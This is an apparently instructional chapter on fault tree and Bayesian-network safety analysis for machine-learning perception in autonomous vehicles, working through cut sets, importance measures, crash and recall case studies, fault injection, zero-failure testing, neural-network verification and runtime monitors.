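Dai and Kantarci assumed a budget of 100 failures per billion hours for the whole car and distributed it at random among the basic events, rather than measuring failure rates. They report that perception is the largest contributor, with 46 of the 100, but this probably reflects how they drew the tree. Eighteen of the tree's events can each cause a collision alone, and eight of those (44 per cent) belong to perception.

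An analyst can also use a Bayesian network to infer the likely circumstances of a failure. Dai (2025), in *Bayesian Validation Based Fault Tree Analysis for Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, calculated that, given a failure to detect an object, the probability of adverse weather was 46 per cent and that of occlusion 59 per cent. These figures mean little until the analyst compares them with how common the conditions are overall. If 59 per cent of all objects were occluded, the second figure would show no effect of occlusion. For the braking car, by contrast, 1 per cent of pedestrians crouch, but about 97 per cent of the people hit would be crouching.

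Gansch and colleagues go further and require every arrow to run from cause to effect, because a correlation can mislead a designer. In one of their examples, a camera network misses fewer objects in bright scenes because these are often sunny, and clear weather helps. In any given weather, it misses slightly more objects at high brightness than at medium brightness. An engineer who relied on the correlation might add software that brightens the images. In the paper's model, this raises the share of missed objects from 5.5 to 5.66 per cent, while shifting the images towards medium brightness lowers it to 5.39 per cent.

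### Which events matter most

Engineers with a limited budget want to know which event to work on first, and importance measures rank the events for this purpose. The Birnbaum importance of an event e is the rate at which the probability of the top event changes as the probability of e changes. If the basic events are independent, it equals the difference between two conditional probabilities:

$$I_B(e) = \frac{\partial P(T)}{\partial P(e)} = P(T \mid e) - P(T \mid e')$$

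The risk reduction worth is the factor by which the hazard would become less likely if e never occurred:

$$RRW(e) = \frac{P(T)}{P(T \mid e')}$$

These are the values for the braking car. The last column assumes that engineers eliminate the event without changing the probabilities of the others.

| Event | Birnbaum, independent | RRW, independent | RRW, correlation 0.16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| c1 | 0.0100 | 7.3 | 106 |
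| l1 | 0.0105 | 10.5 | 155 |
| c2 | 0.0001 | 1.05 | 1.00 |
| w | 0.0100 | 1.09 | 1.01 |
| k | 0.0100 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| m | 0.0016 | 1.16 | 1.01 |

A calibration error has the same Birnbaum importance as a miss by the camera network, but almost no risk reduction worth. Calibration errors are already so rare that eliminating them would barely reduce the hazard's probability. But if they became as common as camera misses, they would add as much to that probability as {c1, l1} does under independence. So the workshop has to maintain its calibration checks, and extra money should go to the networks.

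Dependence changes how much improving a network reduces the probability of the hazard. The large numbers in the last column are for a network that misses nobody. With a correlation of 0.16, the lidar detects 83 per cent of the people the camera network misses. If the camera team corrected only those misses, it could report 83 per cent fewer misses, but {c1, l1} would be exactly as probable as before.

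Gansch and colleagues compared these measures in the fault tree and the Bayesian network of their invented two-sensor system. The Birnbaum importance of occlusion was 3.36 × 10⁻⁴ in the tree and 4.39 × 10⁻⁴ in the network. The values differ because dense traffic makes occlusion, which affects the first sensor, more likely and also degrades the second sensor directly. When an object is occluded, the second sensor is therefore more likely to miss it. The tree can't represent this dependence because it treats basic events as independent.

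The larger number still overstates what a repair would achieve. Among unoccluded objects, a miss by the whole system was 2.49 times less likely than average. But unoccluded objects also tend to be in light traffic. If engineers removed the occlusion without changing the traffic, perhaps by mounting the first sensor higher, misses would become only 1.97 times less likely. This figure, which Gansch and colleagues call the interventional risk reduction worth, is the appropriate one for choosing a repair.

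They also looked at pairs of conditions, which play a role similar to cut sets. A heavily occluded object in dense traffic was 32 times as likely to go undetected as an unoccluded one in light traffic. A small, heavily occluded object was about 10 times as likely to go undetected as an unoccluded one of normal size. The second pair affects only the first sensor, so the other sensor can still compensate.

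This takes a lot of data. The table for occlusion alone has nine rows, one for each combination of three object sizes and three traffic levels. Gansch and colleagues recommend having experts draw the arrows but taking the probabilities from data, because people are poor at estimating them. They leave a trial on a real system to future work.

### Three modules on a freight train

Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, used this kind of calculation to check a system against a risk target. The system detects obstacles for a freight train that runs at up to 120 km/h with no staff on board. The top event is that the system reports a clear track when an obstacle is present, and the limit is 10⁻⁷ per hour. This limit is less strict than for a passenger train because a collision endangers fewer people.

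The basic unit is a module with two channels, each with its own camera, processor board and power supply. One channel uses a neural network and the other uses conventional image processing. A voter reports an obstacle if either channel does. The fault tree has one branch for when the channels disagree and the voter mishandles it, and another for when both channels fail at once. Fog, snow and sandstorms can blind both cameras, but Gleirscher and colleagues expect at least one channel to detect that its images have become shapeless or noisy, after which the train stops.

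They translated the tree into a Markov model, a set of states with rates of transition between them, and used a model checker to calculate the module's failure probability as a function of the two channels' error probabilities. Faults in the sensors and the voter turned out to make no significant difference. Published results suggested that neither kind of channel would have an error probability below 0.02, so they took 0.04 for each:

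$$0.04 \times 0.04 = 0.0016$$

The paper assumes that an obstacle or degraded input occurs twice a day, or 2/24 times an hour. It reports a hazard rate of 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour for one module, but its own factors give 2/24 × 0.0016 = 1.3 × 10⁻⁴. The error doesn't affect the conclusion, because both figures are hundreds of times above the limit.

The train therefore gets three modules, trained differently and running different image-processing software, and it brakes unless all three agree that the track is clear. The hazard then requires all three to miss the same obstacle:

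$$\frac{2}{24} \times 0.0016^3 = 3.4 \times 10^{-10} \text{ per hour}$$

This is almost 300 times below the limit, and Gleirscher and colleagues conclude that cameras alone can achieve adequate safety.

The margin depends on independence between the channels in each module and between the modules themselves. A correlation of ρ between channel failures raises a module's failure probability from 0.0016 to 0.0016 + 0.0384ρ. The system exceeds the limit when that probability is above 0.0106, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.235. Much less dependence is tolerable between modules. If a fraction β of each module's failures is common to all three, the hazard rate is at least β × 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, which exceeds the limit when β is above 0.00075. At 1 per cent, the lowest generic value for β, the rate is 13 times the limit.

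| What the modules share | Hazard rate per hour | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 293 times below |
| 0.075% of failures | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | At the limit |
| 1% of failures | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 13 times above |
| 10% of failures | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 133 times above |

All six channels have cameras and observe the same object. The system exceeds its limit if the other two modules also miss the object, such as a snow-covered fallen tree, in more than about 1 in 1,300 of one module's failures.

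Gleirscher and colleagues propose a test of independence, but only for the two channels within a module. For each image, an algorithm identifies the pixels that were essential to each channel's answer. A chi-squared test then checks whether the two channels' pixel maps are independent. If the maps are independent, Gleirscher and colleagues infer that the channels' errors are too, without comparing the errors themselves.

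That inference doesn't hold, because one channel might rely on an obstacle's outline and the other on its texture, and the snow-covered tree could lack both. The test may also reject good channels, since two channels that both work will usually find the obstacle in the same part of the image, so their maps should be dependent. Counting joint misses is more direct. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the modules share less than 0.075 per cent of their failures, engineers would need about 4,000 failures of one module with none shared by the other two. At a failure probability of 0.0016, that takes about 2.5 million encounters with obstacles.

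Regulation is also an obstacle. Gleirscher and colleagues point out that under EN 50129, the European standard for safety-related electronic systems in railway signalling, redundancy counts as a route to fail-safe design only for random hardware faults, not for design errors, software errors or the failures of an imperfectly trained network. They conclude that the train can't be certified under the existing railway standards alone and propose using ANSI/UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products that allows the failure model to include errors from machine learning. The restriction in EN 50129 is sound because redundancy protects against faults that seldom occur in both copies at once, such as a worn-out relay, while identical copies of a network make the same errors on the same input.

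## Looking for assumptions the tree leaves out

The braking car's four minimal cut sets are complete only for the events in its tree. The algebra finds every combination of the six listed events that causes the hazard, but an assumption that nobody wrote down appears in no cut set, and no path set requires it to hold. Checking the algebra again can't reveal the omission, so the analyst has to look for encounters in which the hazard occurs, or nearly occurs, without any listed cut set occurring. These can come from accidents, deliberately injected faults and simulations. The number of causes seen only once gives an idea of how many remain unseen.

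### The Tempe crash as a cut set

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber's self-driving division was testing with its own driving software hit and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk. An operator sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The software reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. It detected the woman when the car was about 107 m away, but it kept changing how it classified her.

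| Seconds before impact | Software's classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle, alternating with unknown object | Standing still, or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Standing still, then moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
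| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of where the object had been, so it could not work out that she was crossing. Its design also did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It could brake at no more than 7 m/s², and only by building up to that gradually. Within those limits, the car needed about 42 m to stop. At the speed it was travelling, it covered that distance in 2.1 seconds, so the software recognised the danger about 0.9 seconds too late.

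The system then waited another second before acting, a delay Uber had built in to avoid braking hard for false alarms. If a collision was still unavoidable after the delay, the system was designed only to sound an alarm and slow the car gently. Volvo's own emergency braking was off, as it always was when Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. The operator, whose phone was streaming a television show, was looking down until about a second before impact.

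To find the minimal cut set, the analyst asks of each event whether the collision would have happened without it.

| Event | Did the collision depend on it? | Would an earlier tree have included it? |
|---|---|---|
| The software predicts the crossing too late | Yes. In Uber's simulation, revised software braked more than 4 seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision. | Probably not |
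| The software waits a second before braking | No. It was already too late to stop within the braking limits. | Yes, from the specification |
| Volvo's emergency braking is off | Probably. In Volvo's simulation, it avoided 17 of 20 variants of the collision and cut the impact speed to under 16 km/h in the rest. | Yes, from the specification |
| The operator is not watching the road | Probably. NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would likely have had time to react. | Yes. Uber had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy. |

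If the top event is any contact with the pedestrian, the minimal cut set contains the late prediction, the disabled Volvo system and the inattentive operator. The braking delay belongs in a tree for severe collisions, though braking at once within the software's limits would have lowered the impact speed only from 63 km/h to about 56.

The simulations leave some doubt about this set. Volvo assumed ideal sensors in its simulation. Uber tested several software changes together, so its results can't show whether keeping the track history alone would have been enough.

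The Volvo system was off whenever Uber's software drove, so the event "Volvo system does not intervene" had a probability of 1. A late prediction and an inattentive operator were therefore enough to cause a crash.

The late prediction is the event an earlier tree would most easily have left out. A branch labelled "the sensors fail to detect the pedestrian" would not have covered it, because the sensors did detect her. The braking car's tree has the same gap, because its six assumptions concern a person already in the car's path. None of them requires the software to predict that someone beside the path will step into it.

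Uber trained its operators for pedestrians who cross away from crosswalks, and the operators told investigators that they routinely met them. An analyst could have found this gap by listing everything the operators trained for and checking whether each item appeared in the tree. That check takes little effort, but it only finds dangers that somebody in the company has already noticed.

### Closed freeway lanes

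The robotaxi company Waymo had a different problem with an assumption about its operating domain, that the lane ahead is open to traffic. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo's recall filing with the US road safety regulator, describes the first incidents. In six events in Phoenix in April 2026, Waymo's cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction. Waymo says the cars failed to recognise the zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

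Those two causes give two minimal cut sets for "the car drives at speed into a closed lane". One contains the closure and the failure to recognise it, and the other contains the closure and the wrong priority. The second can occur even if perception works perfectly, so an analyst who searched only for perception errors would miss it.

Waymo updated its software in June to deal with both causes and returned to freeways on 25 June. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that three of its cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 on 5 November. The next day, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic on Interstate 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the driverless freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety" and barred it. Waymo said that the Route 101 incident involved no injuries or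 collisions and described the episodes as largely isolated. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the company later recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because vehicles had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

The November closure shows that the June repair did not work for every closure. It doesn't reveal a missing assumption, because Waymo had known about closures since April. Tests on more kinds of closure might have helped, whereas a longer list of assumptions would not have.

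The police traffic break looks more like a real gap. The June update improved the response to emergency vehicles "when the AV detects that it may be in a construction zone", and a traffic break on an open freeway might not meet that condition. When a repair depends on a condition like this, the analyst should add the condition to the tree as an assumption.

### Injecting faults

Engineers can look for missing assumptions before an incident occurs by corrupting sensor data on purpose and checking whether the tree accounts for what happens. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, published in November 2026, provides a catalogue of faults and a free toolkit for injecting them. An analyst can compare the catalogue's five categories with the braking car's tree.

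| Category | Example | Event in the braking car's tree |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | A lidar's laser weakens with age | None |
| Environmental | Fog, or glare from a low sun | w, c2 |
| Calibration | A sensor drifts out of alignment | k |
| Software | A camera keeps sending the same image | None |
| Synergistic | Several different faults interact | Some combinations |

The comparison alone reveals two kinds of fault for which the tree has no event of its own.

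The toolkit contains 94 routines (41 for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar), each with four levels of severity. A routine can corrupt consecutive frames, which suits a hazard that requires a persistent miss. It also labels every frame it changes.

Suppose engineers freeze the camera's output just before the pedestrian comes into view and hold it for 16 frames. The network correctly reports an empty road in each one. Event c1 has not occurred, because the network would have detected this person in a live image. The monitor measures normal brightness and contrast, so it raises no alarm. The camera channel therefore misses the pedestrian for a reason that is not in the tree.

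Let f be the event that the camera's output freezes. Adding f alongside c1 in the camera channel gives a new minimal cut set, {f, l1}. The engineers should then check whether the fault that froze the camera could freeze the lidar too. If both sensors send their data through one computer, a fault in that computer could be a single point of failure.

The toolkit's software faults occur before the data reach the network, so they can't make the network overlook a crouching person in a sharp image. The paper shows examples of corrupted data from a public driving dataset but doesn't measure how well detectors handle them. Testing every camera routine with every lidar routine takes 1,107 runs at one severity level and 17,712 across all combinations of the four levels. The toolkit also can't reveal a fault that is missing from both its catalogue and the tree.

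### Scenarios from language models

A simulation can also combine ordinary circumstances in ways that nobody has thought to test. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) uses language models to choose the combinations. One model reads the system's requirements and descriptions of the system and its surroundings, then writes a scenario. A second model criticises it, and the first revises it. A simulator runs the scenario and measures the system's performance. Depending on the result, the program generates similar scenarios or something new. Finally, it groups the scenarios by their scores and descriptions to identify the conditions that caused poor performance.

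The whole process runs on a laptop. Hodge and colleagues report that it found more edge cases and hazards than the baseline methods. Their scenarios consist of obstacles, waypoints and goals, so the result may not hold in city traffic.

This work relates to ISO 21448, which sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are safe. Listed cut sets describe known, unsafe scenarios, and the search for missing assumptions concerns the unknown, unsafe ones.

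For the braking car, an analyst could give the model the six assumptions and ask for a scenario in which all of them hold and the car still hits someone. The model might suggest a bend in the road. If the bend has a radius of 100 m, a pedestrian standing in the car's lane 40 m ahead is about 8 m to one side of a straight line from the car, and still 1.8 m to one side in the sixteenth frame, at 19 m. A controller that assumes a straight path checks a strip only 0.9 m either side of the centre, so it doesn't brake in time, even though both networks have detected the person, the air is clear and the calibration is good. The tree therefore needs another assumption, that the software predicts the car's path correctly.

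A simulator can only reveal dangers that its builders modelled. If simulated laser pulses reflect off wet black clothing as strongly as off dry white clothing, no scenario will show that the lidar misses people in the rain. The model that writes the scenarios may also stay too close to the description it received, which can leave out the same assumptions as the tree.

Language models can work on the tree directly too, but there is little evidence yet on how well they find missing branches. *JFTA-Bench* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a related skill. It gave models a complete fault tree and asked them to find what was wrong with a machine by questioning a simulated user, who answered vaguely and at some point corrected an earlier statement. The 3,130 test cases were based on 126 trees with an average of 140 nodes each. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, finding all the faults in 53.76 per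 cent of cases, and DeepSeek-V3.2 led the open models with 41.40 per cent. Both models date from 2025, so the scores probably understate what current models can do.

An analyst may learn more from how Wang and colleagues built the benchmark than from the scores. Experts wrote trees for three failure scenarios, two language models drafted the other 123, and experts then reviewed the drafts. Models can evidently produce drafts worth reviewing, but an expert who reviews a plausible tree can easily overlook what it leaves out.

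A more direct test would be to delete events from finished trees and ask a model what is missing. If the analyst removed w from the braking car's tree, for example, the model's output should mention fog. Some of the deleted events would have to be less obvious than fog, and the trees should be unpublished, since published ones may be in the model's training data.

### Estimating the causes nobody has seen

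All these searches leave something out, and a statistical method can estimate how much. I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. Suppose a fleet of test cars logs 2,000 persistent misses by the camera channel, and engineers trace each one to a cause. Some causes, such as crouching, appear hundreds of times. Forty causes appear exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the probability that the next miss has a cause not yet in the log is

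$$\frac{n_1}{N} = \frac{40}{2000} = 2\%$$

where n₁ is the number of causes seen once and N is the number of misses.

To see why this works, pick one of the 2,000 misses at random and pretend that it came last. Its cause was new at that point only if none of the other 1,999 misses shares it, which is true of 40 misses out of 2,000. More formally, if cause i accounts for a share pᵢ of all misses, then

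$$\frac{E[n_1]}{N} = \sum_i p_i\,(1-p_i)^{N-1}$$

The right-hand side is the expected probability that a miss has a cause that did not appear in the N − 1 misses before it. The formula does not require knowing how many causes exist. The estimate has some random error. If 15 causes appeared exactly twice, its 95 per cent interval runs from about 1.2 to 2.8 per cent.

The estimate depends on how the engineers group the causes. If they treat "crouching beside a van" and "crouching beside a car" as different causes, more causes appear only once and the estimate rises. If they put everything under "unusual appearance", the estimate falls to zero. They should set the rules for grouping before they count, perhaps by treating two misses as having the same cause if the same repair would prevent both. They should also count each encounter once, because three logged misses of the same person would make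 a cause seen in one encounter look like a recurring one.

The formula also assumes that future misses come from the same mix of causes as the logged ones. Suppose the fleet collected its log during a summer in Phoenix and then moves to Boston for the winter, where snow causes a tenth of all misses. At least 10 per cent of misses now have a cause that is not in the log, but the formula still gives 2 per cent because it uses only the Phoenix data. Retraining the network also changes the mix of causes. After any such change, the engineers need a new log.

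### An event for the unlisted cause

The analyst can put what remains into the tree as an event of its own. Let x be the event that something not listed in the tree causes the hazard. It goes directly under the top event:

$$T = c_1 l_1 + w m + k m + c_2 l_1 m + x$$

The tree now has a minimal cut set with one member, {x}. Every minimal path set gains the assumption X, that no unlisted cause produces the hazard, so {M, C1} becomes {M, C1, X}. X is a weaker kind of assumption than the others because nobody can check it during an encounter. An analyst can establish a violation only after the hazard has occurred, and only if no other cut set explains it.

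The Good-Turing estimate gives a rough probability for x. If the camera channel misses 1 pedestrian in 100 and 2 per cent of those misses have a new cause, a miss with a new cause happens in 1 encounter in 5,000. How much this raises the probability of the hazard depends on whether the new causes also affect the lidar.

| Effect of the new causes | Probability of x per encounter |
|---|---|
| They affect only the camera, and the lidar misses 1 person in 100 independently | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
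| They always affect both channels | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |

The second figure is larger than 1.16 × 10⁻⁴, the total for all four listed cut sets if every failure is independent. It may count some misses twice, because c1 already covers every reason the camera network might fail to recognise a person. But it leaves out hazards that occur without a camera miss, such as a late prediction or the bend in the road.

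Only a record of whole encounters covers those hazards. If N encounters pass without an unexplained collision, the probability of x is below about 3/N with 95 per cent confidence. Showing that x is rarer than 1 in a million therefore takes about 3 million encounters, the same number as for joint misses. At one encounter every 1,000 hours, that is 3 billion hours of driving. Near misses that no listed cut set explains can reveal missing assumptions much sooner, but they can't prove that the tree includes them all.

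So a carmaker can claim only that the causes listed in the tree won't produce the hazard as long as, say, M and C1 hold, and that unlisted causes produce it at a rate below 3/N per encounter under the conditions in which it collected the data. With only 10,000 recorded encounters, the second claim allows up to 3 unexplained collisions per 10,000 encounters, however small the probabilities of the listed cut sets are.

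## Choosing evidence, monitors and redesigns from the cut sets

To prevent a hazard, a designer has to make at least one event in every minimal cut set impossible or rare. Sets with a single event need attention first, followed by sets whose events share a cause.

### Where to redesign first

In the braking car, one single-event set is {u}, where both networks ignore a person lying on the road. More testing would only measure u more precisely. If relabelling and retraining don't remove u, engineers can add a component that still works when u occurs, such as a thermal camera whose network learned from different labels. No redesign removes the other single-event set, {x}, which stands for unlisted causes.

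Some cut sets are effectively smaller than they look because one of their events is always present, like the Volvo's disabled braking in the Tempe crash. For example, a delivery van that works only at night may always be in unfamiliar light. If so, the set {c2, l1, m} behaves like {l1, m}, and its probability rises from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ using the earlier illustrative figures. Before counting a set's events, the analyst should cross out any that are nearly certain for the fleet.

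Among the larger sets, {c1, l1} is the most urgent because it accounts for 99 per cent of the hazard probability if misses by the two networks have a correlation of 0.16. Engineers should collect training images of the people both networks miss, since the lidar already covers the camera's other misses. In {w, m}, the fog that blinds the sensors may also mislead the monitor, which checks the same raw data. A separate visibility meter would give the monitor a signal that doesn't come from either sensor.

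After that, engineers can use importance measures and cost to set the order. For example, they could put the camera and the lidar on separate mounts. This would replace the set {k, m} with four sets of three events each, such as "the camera mount twists, the lidar network misses the person, and the monitor fails". If one knock can't twist both mounts, the combined probability of these sets is about 7 × 10⁻⁸, a fourteenth of the 10⁻⁶ for {k, m}. But this lowers the total of 1.7 × 10⁻³ by less than 0.1%.

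### Choosing a path set to defend

A developer could instead promise that all the assumptions in one path set hold. Both {M, L1} and {L1, W, K} rely on the lidar network, so the choice between them depends on how hard M is to guarantee compared with W and K together.

| | {M, L1} | {L1, W, K} |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | The lidar network detects the person | The same |
| Fog and spray | The monitor notices them in time and slows the car | The car never drives in them |
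| Sensor mount | The monitor notices a twist in time | The mount is within tolerance on every trip |
| Main running cost | False alarms slow the car | Cancelled trips and frequent inspections |

For a vehicle that stays inside a warehouse, {L1, W, K} is the better choice because W is easy to guarantee and a daily calibration check is easy to arrange. The maker of a private car can't promise that its customers will never drive in fog, so it has to justify M.

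Neither path set is enough by itself. With the illustrative probabilities, {M, L1} holds in 98.0 per cent of encounters and {L1, W, K} in 98.9 per cent. The lidar network's misses limit both figures. The developer also needs evidence for C1, to cover the people the lidar misses.

With the same figures and a correlation of 0.16, the monitor halves the hazard probability, from about 0.0033 to 0.0017. If the two networks failed independently, it would reduce the probability about fifteenfold. A developer who assumes independence will therefore overestimate the benefit of a better monitor and underestimate the benefit of fixing the joint misses.

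### Testing with no failures

C1 and L1 are about detecting people, and the natural evidence is a series of encounters in which the network misses nobody. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of n independent encounters without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below p, engineers need that chance to be at most 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

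That comes to about 300 encounters for a miss rate of 0.01 and 30,000 for 0.0001. If one miss occurs, the test can continue, but it then needs about 4.7/p encounters, or roughly 470 for a miss rate of 0.01.

A network that only just meets the target, missing exactly 1 person in 100, has a 5 per cent chance of passing the test of 300 encounters without a miss. To have a 90 per cent chance of passing, a network needs a true miss rate of about 1 in 2,800.

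The formula counts encounters, not frames, and assumes that engineers sample them as they occur on the road. Three hundred runs past the same dummy provide little evidence of how the component performs on pedestrians, even though they measure its performance on that dummy well.

The same arithmetic applies to monitors. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) reports a monitor that raised no false alarms in 100 normal driving scenarios, and gives an upper limit of 3.6 per cent on its false-alarm rate. (This is higher than the 3 per cent from the formula above because it is the upper end of a two-sided interval.) The monitor also caught 29 of 31 silent failures, meaning wrong outputs with no error message. On the same two-sided basis, its miss rate could be as high as 21 per cent, so 31 cases can't support the value of 0.01 used for m in the braking car's tree.

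### What a proof about a network covers

Formal verification can cover every small change to an image, which testing can't. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network's answer stays correct for every input within a stated distance of a given input. Verification suits an assumption such as "sensor noise of up to two brightness steps per pixel does not hide a pedestrian whom the network otherwise detects".

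*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) shows how far such proofs reach for small networks that classify pictures of 32 by 32 pixels. In the best result for changes of up to 2 brightness steps out of 255, the network classified 83.5 per cent of the pictures correctly, and the verifier proved that 66.0 per cent stay correct under every such change. For changes of up to 8 steps, the figures were 57.2 and 35.5 per cent.

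The competition's object detector is a cut-down version of YOLO, a widely used family of detectors, and takes 52 by 52 pixel images. The property to prove is that at least one predicted box still finds the object, which is close to what the braking car needs from a single frame. The vision transformers, a newer type of image network, have only two or three layers. One task does use a full-sized image classifier with 138 million parameters, and the permitted changes to its input range from a single pixel to the whole image.

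In another task, which concerns a moving camera, the proof covers rotations only up to about 0.00025 degrees. The twist that endangers the braking car is thousands of times larger, so a proof of this kind can't replace calibration checks.

A proof does not cover people who look unlike anyone in the test images, because it starts from an image the engineers already have. It can also be wrong. Out of 3,373 problems, the competition's organisers counted 94 answers from one verifier and 58 from another as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. The winning program had one such answer. An analyst who uses a proof as evidence should run a second verifier or ask for a proof that an independent program can check. Ladner and colleagues describe such checkable proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition.

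All these properties concern a network by itself. Sasaki and colleagues (2026) report on a companion competition, ARCH-COMP, that tests whether a whole loop containing a neural network stays safe as it runs. This property is closer to the top event of a fault tree, but the analyst still needs a model of the images the camera will produce.

### Operating limits

C2 and W depend on the light and the weather, so changing the network cannot make them true. A developer can only keep the car out of conditions that violate them, which requires the car to recognise those conditions.

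*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car designed to offer hands-off driving only on motorways. On an ordinary road beside a motorway, the car wrongly places itself on the motorway and offers hands-off driving. The driver accepts, and the car may leave its lane. The conventional analysis under ISO 26262 gave this function no safety rating because the driver remains responsible for checking the road, but the analysis under ISO 21448 found a hazard that could cause severe injuries.

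Their sample requirement for the check is that it be right at least 99 per cent of the time, with no more than one error in ten hours of driving. At five checks a second, 99 per cent accuracy permits 1,800 errors in ten hours, far more than the one allowed. A reviewer should ask which of the two requirements the test measured.

### Three places to put a monitor

*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) sorts monitors that work outside a network by what they examine.

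| What the monitor examines | Example for the braking car | What it can overlook |
|---|---|---|
| The input | Image brightness, number of lidar returns | A crouching person in a sharp, well-lit image |
| The network's internal state | Activations (the numbers passed between layers) unlike those seen during correct detections | People for whom the network has learned no distinctive features |
| The output | A pedestrian who vanishes from one frame to the next | A pedestrian who was never on the list |

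The braking car's monitor is of the first kind and can't catch c1. Output monitors also have trouble with c1. *TRIM* (2026), which proposes an internal-state monitor for lidar detectors, notes that a missed object may leave no candidate detection, so there is no confidence score to check. It also cites evidence that the early layers of a lidar network are more informative than the last layers because they keep more spatial detail.

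Suppose engineers add an internal-state monitor to catch the camera network's misses, and let r be the event that the monitor fails to catch one. The most probable cut set, {c1, l1}, then becomes {c1, l1, r}. How much the monitor helps depends on how often r occurs when c1 and l1 have both occurred.

### How well monitors work

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of a monitor, because a monitor that never raises an alarm can still be accurate. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier et al., 2026) uses three better measures. The safety gain is the share of tested images on which the network is wrong and the monitor rejects the image. The residual hazard is the share on which the network is wrong and the monitor accepts the image. The availability cost is the share on which the network is right but the monitor rejects the image.

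They tested a network that finds the runway in pictures taken during landing. It failed a strict standard for locating the runway on 20.2 per cent of 2,212 synthetic images. One monitor used the aircraft's position and attitude to check that it was inside the operating domain. Another checked image properties such as brightness, and a third examined the network's internal state. With all three monitors, the safety gain was 9.7 per cent, the residual hazard 10.5 per cent and the availability cost 31.1 per cent. The table restates their results as rates.

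| Monitor | Share of all images rejected | Share of the network's errors caught | Share of its correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating domain | 20.5% | 23% | 20% |
| Input | 19.1% | 20% | 19% |
| Internal state | 10.6% | 20% | 8% |
| All three | 40.8% | 48% | 39% |

A monitor that rejected a fifth of the images at random would catch a fifth of the errors. On these images, the operating-domain and input monitors did hardly better than chance, and the internal-state monitor did about twice as well as chance. Dario and colleagues conclude that the three kinds complement each other, and the gain from combining them is nearly the sum of their separate gains. They also acknowledge that the monitors reject too many good results to be used in a safety-critical system.

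The input monitor did much better when the researchers degraded the images. In medium artificial fog, it caught 76 per cent of the errors, though it also rejected 79 per cent of the correct results. It missed 24 per cent of the errors, slightly worse than the 20 per cent failure rate in fog considered earlier for the braking car's monitor. Results from runway images are a poor guide to pedestrian detection, but this one makes an untested value of 0.01 for m hard to defend.

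*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) tests a monitor for missed people. The monitor compares the internal state of a YOLO detector with the output of DINO, a general-purpose vision network, and rejects the image when the two don't match. The detector alone found 64.3 per cent of the people in a set of everyday photographs. With the monitor set to reject 5 per cent of the images on which the detector had missed nobody, the detector found 84.5 per cent of the people in the remaining images. In rain, snow and fog, the share rose only from 66.1 to 71.4 per cent.

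A 5 per cent false-alarm rate per image is also high for a car. At 10 images a second, it means a false alarm every two seconds on average. A designer could require five alarms in a row before the car slows, but that would take half a second of the 1.6 seconds available.

### When the monitor fails with the network

Zimmermann and colleagues also tried three monitors that learn what the detector's internal state looks like on training images where it found everyone, and flag images where that state looks different. The monitors scored between 52 and 54 per cent at separating safe from unsafe images, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

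A plausible reason is that if the training images contain few crouching people, the network may never learn features that distinguish them from the background. Its internal state for a street with a crouching person then resembles its state for an empty street, so a monitor trained on the same images and features does not flag the input. The same person causes both c1 and r, so {c1, l1, r} is almost as probable as {c1, l1}.

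Noise can have a similar effect. On Dario and colleagues' noisiest images, the runway network was wrong 82 per cent of the time, and the internal-state monitor caught about 6 per cent of those errors. The input monitor caught all of them, but only because it rejected every image.

The comparison with DINO suggests that a second source of information helps, but it doesn't guarantee that the monitor and the network fail independently. Zimmermann and colleagues trained their monitor on photographs from the same collection used to train the detector, and DINO may have trouble recognising some of the same people. The developer therefore has to count joint failures of the monitor and the network, just as for the camera and the lidar.

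### Weakest assumptions as monitors

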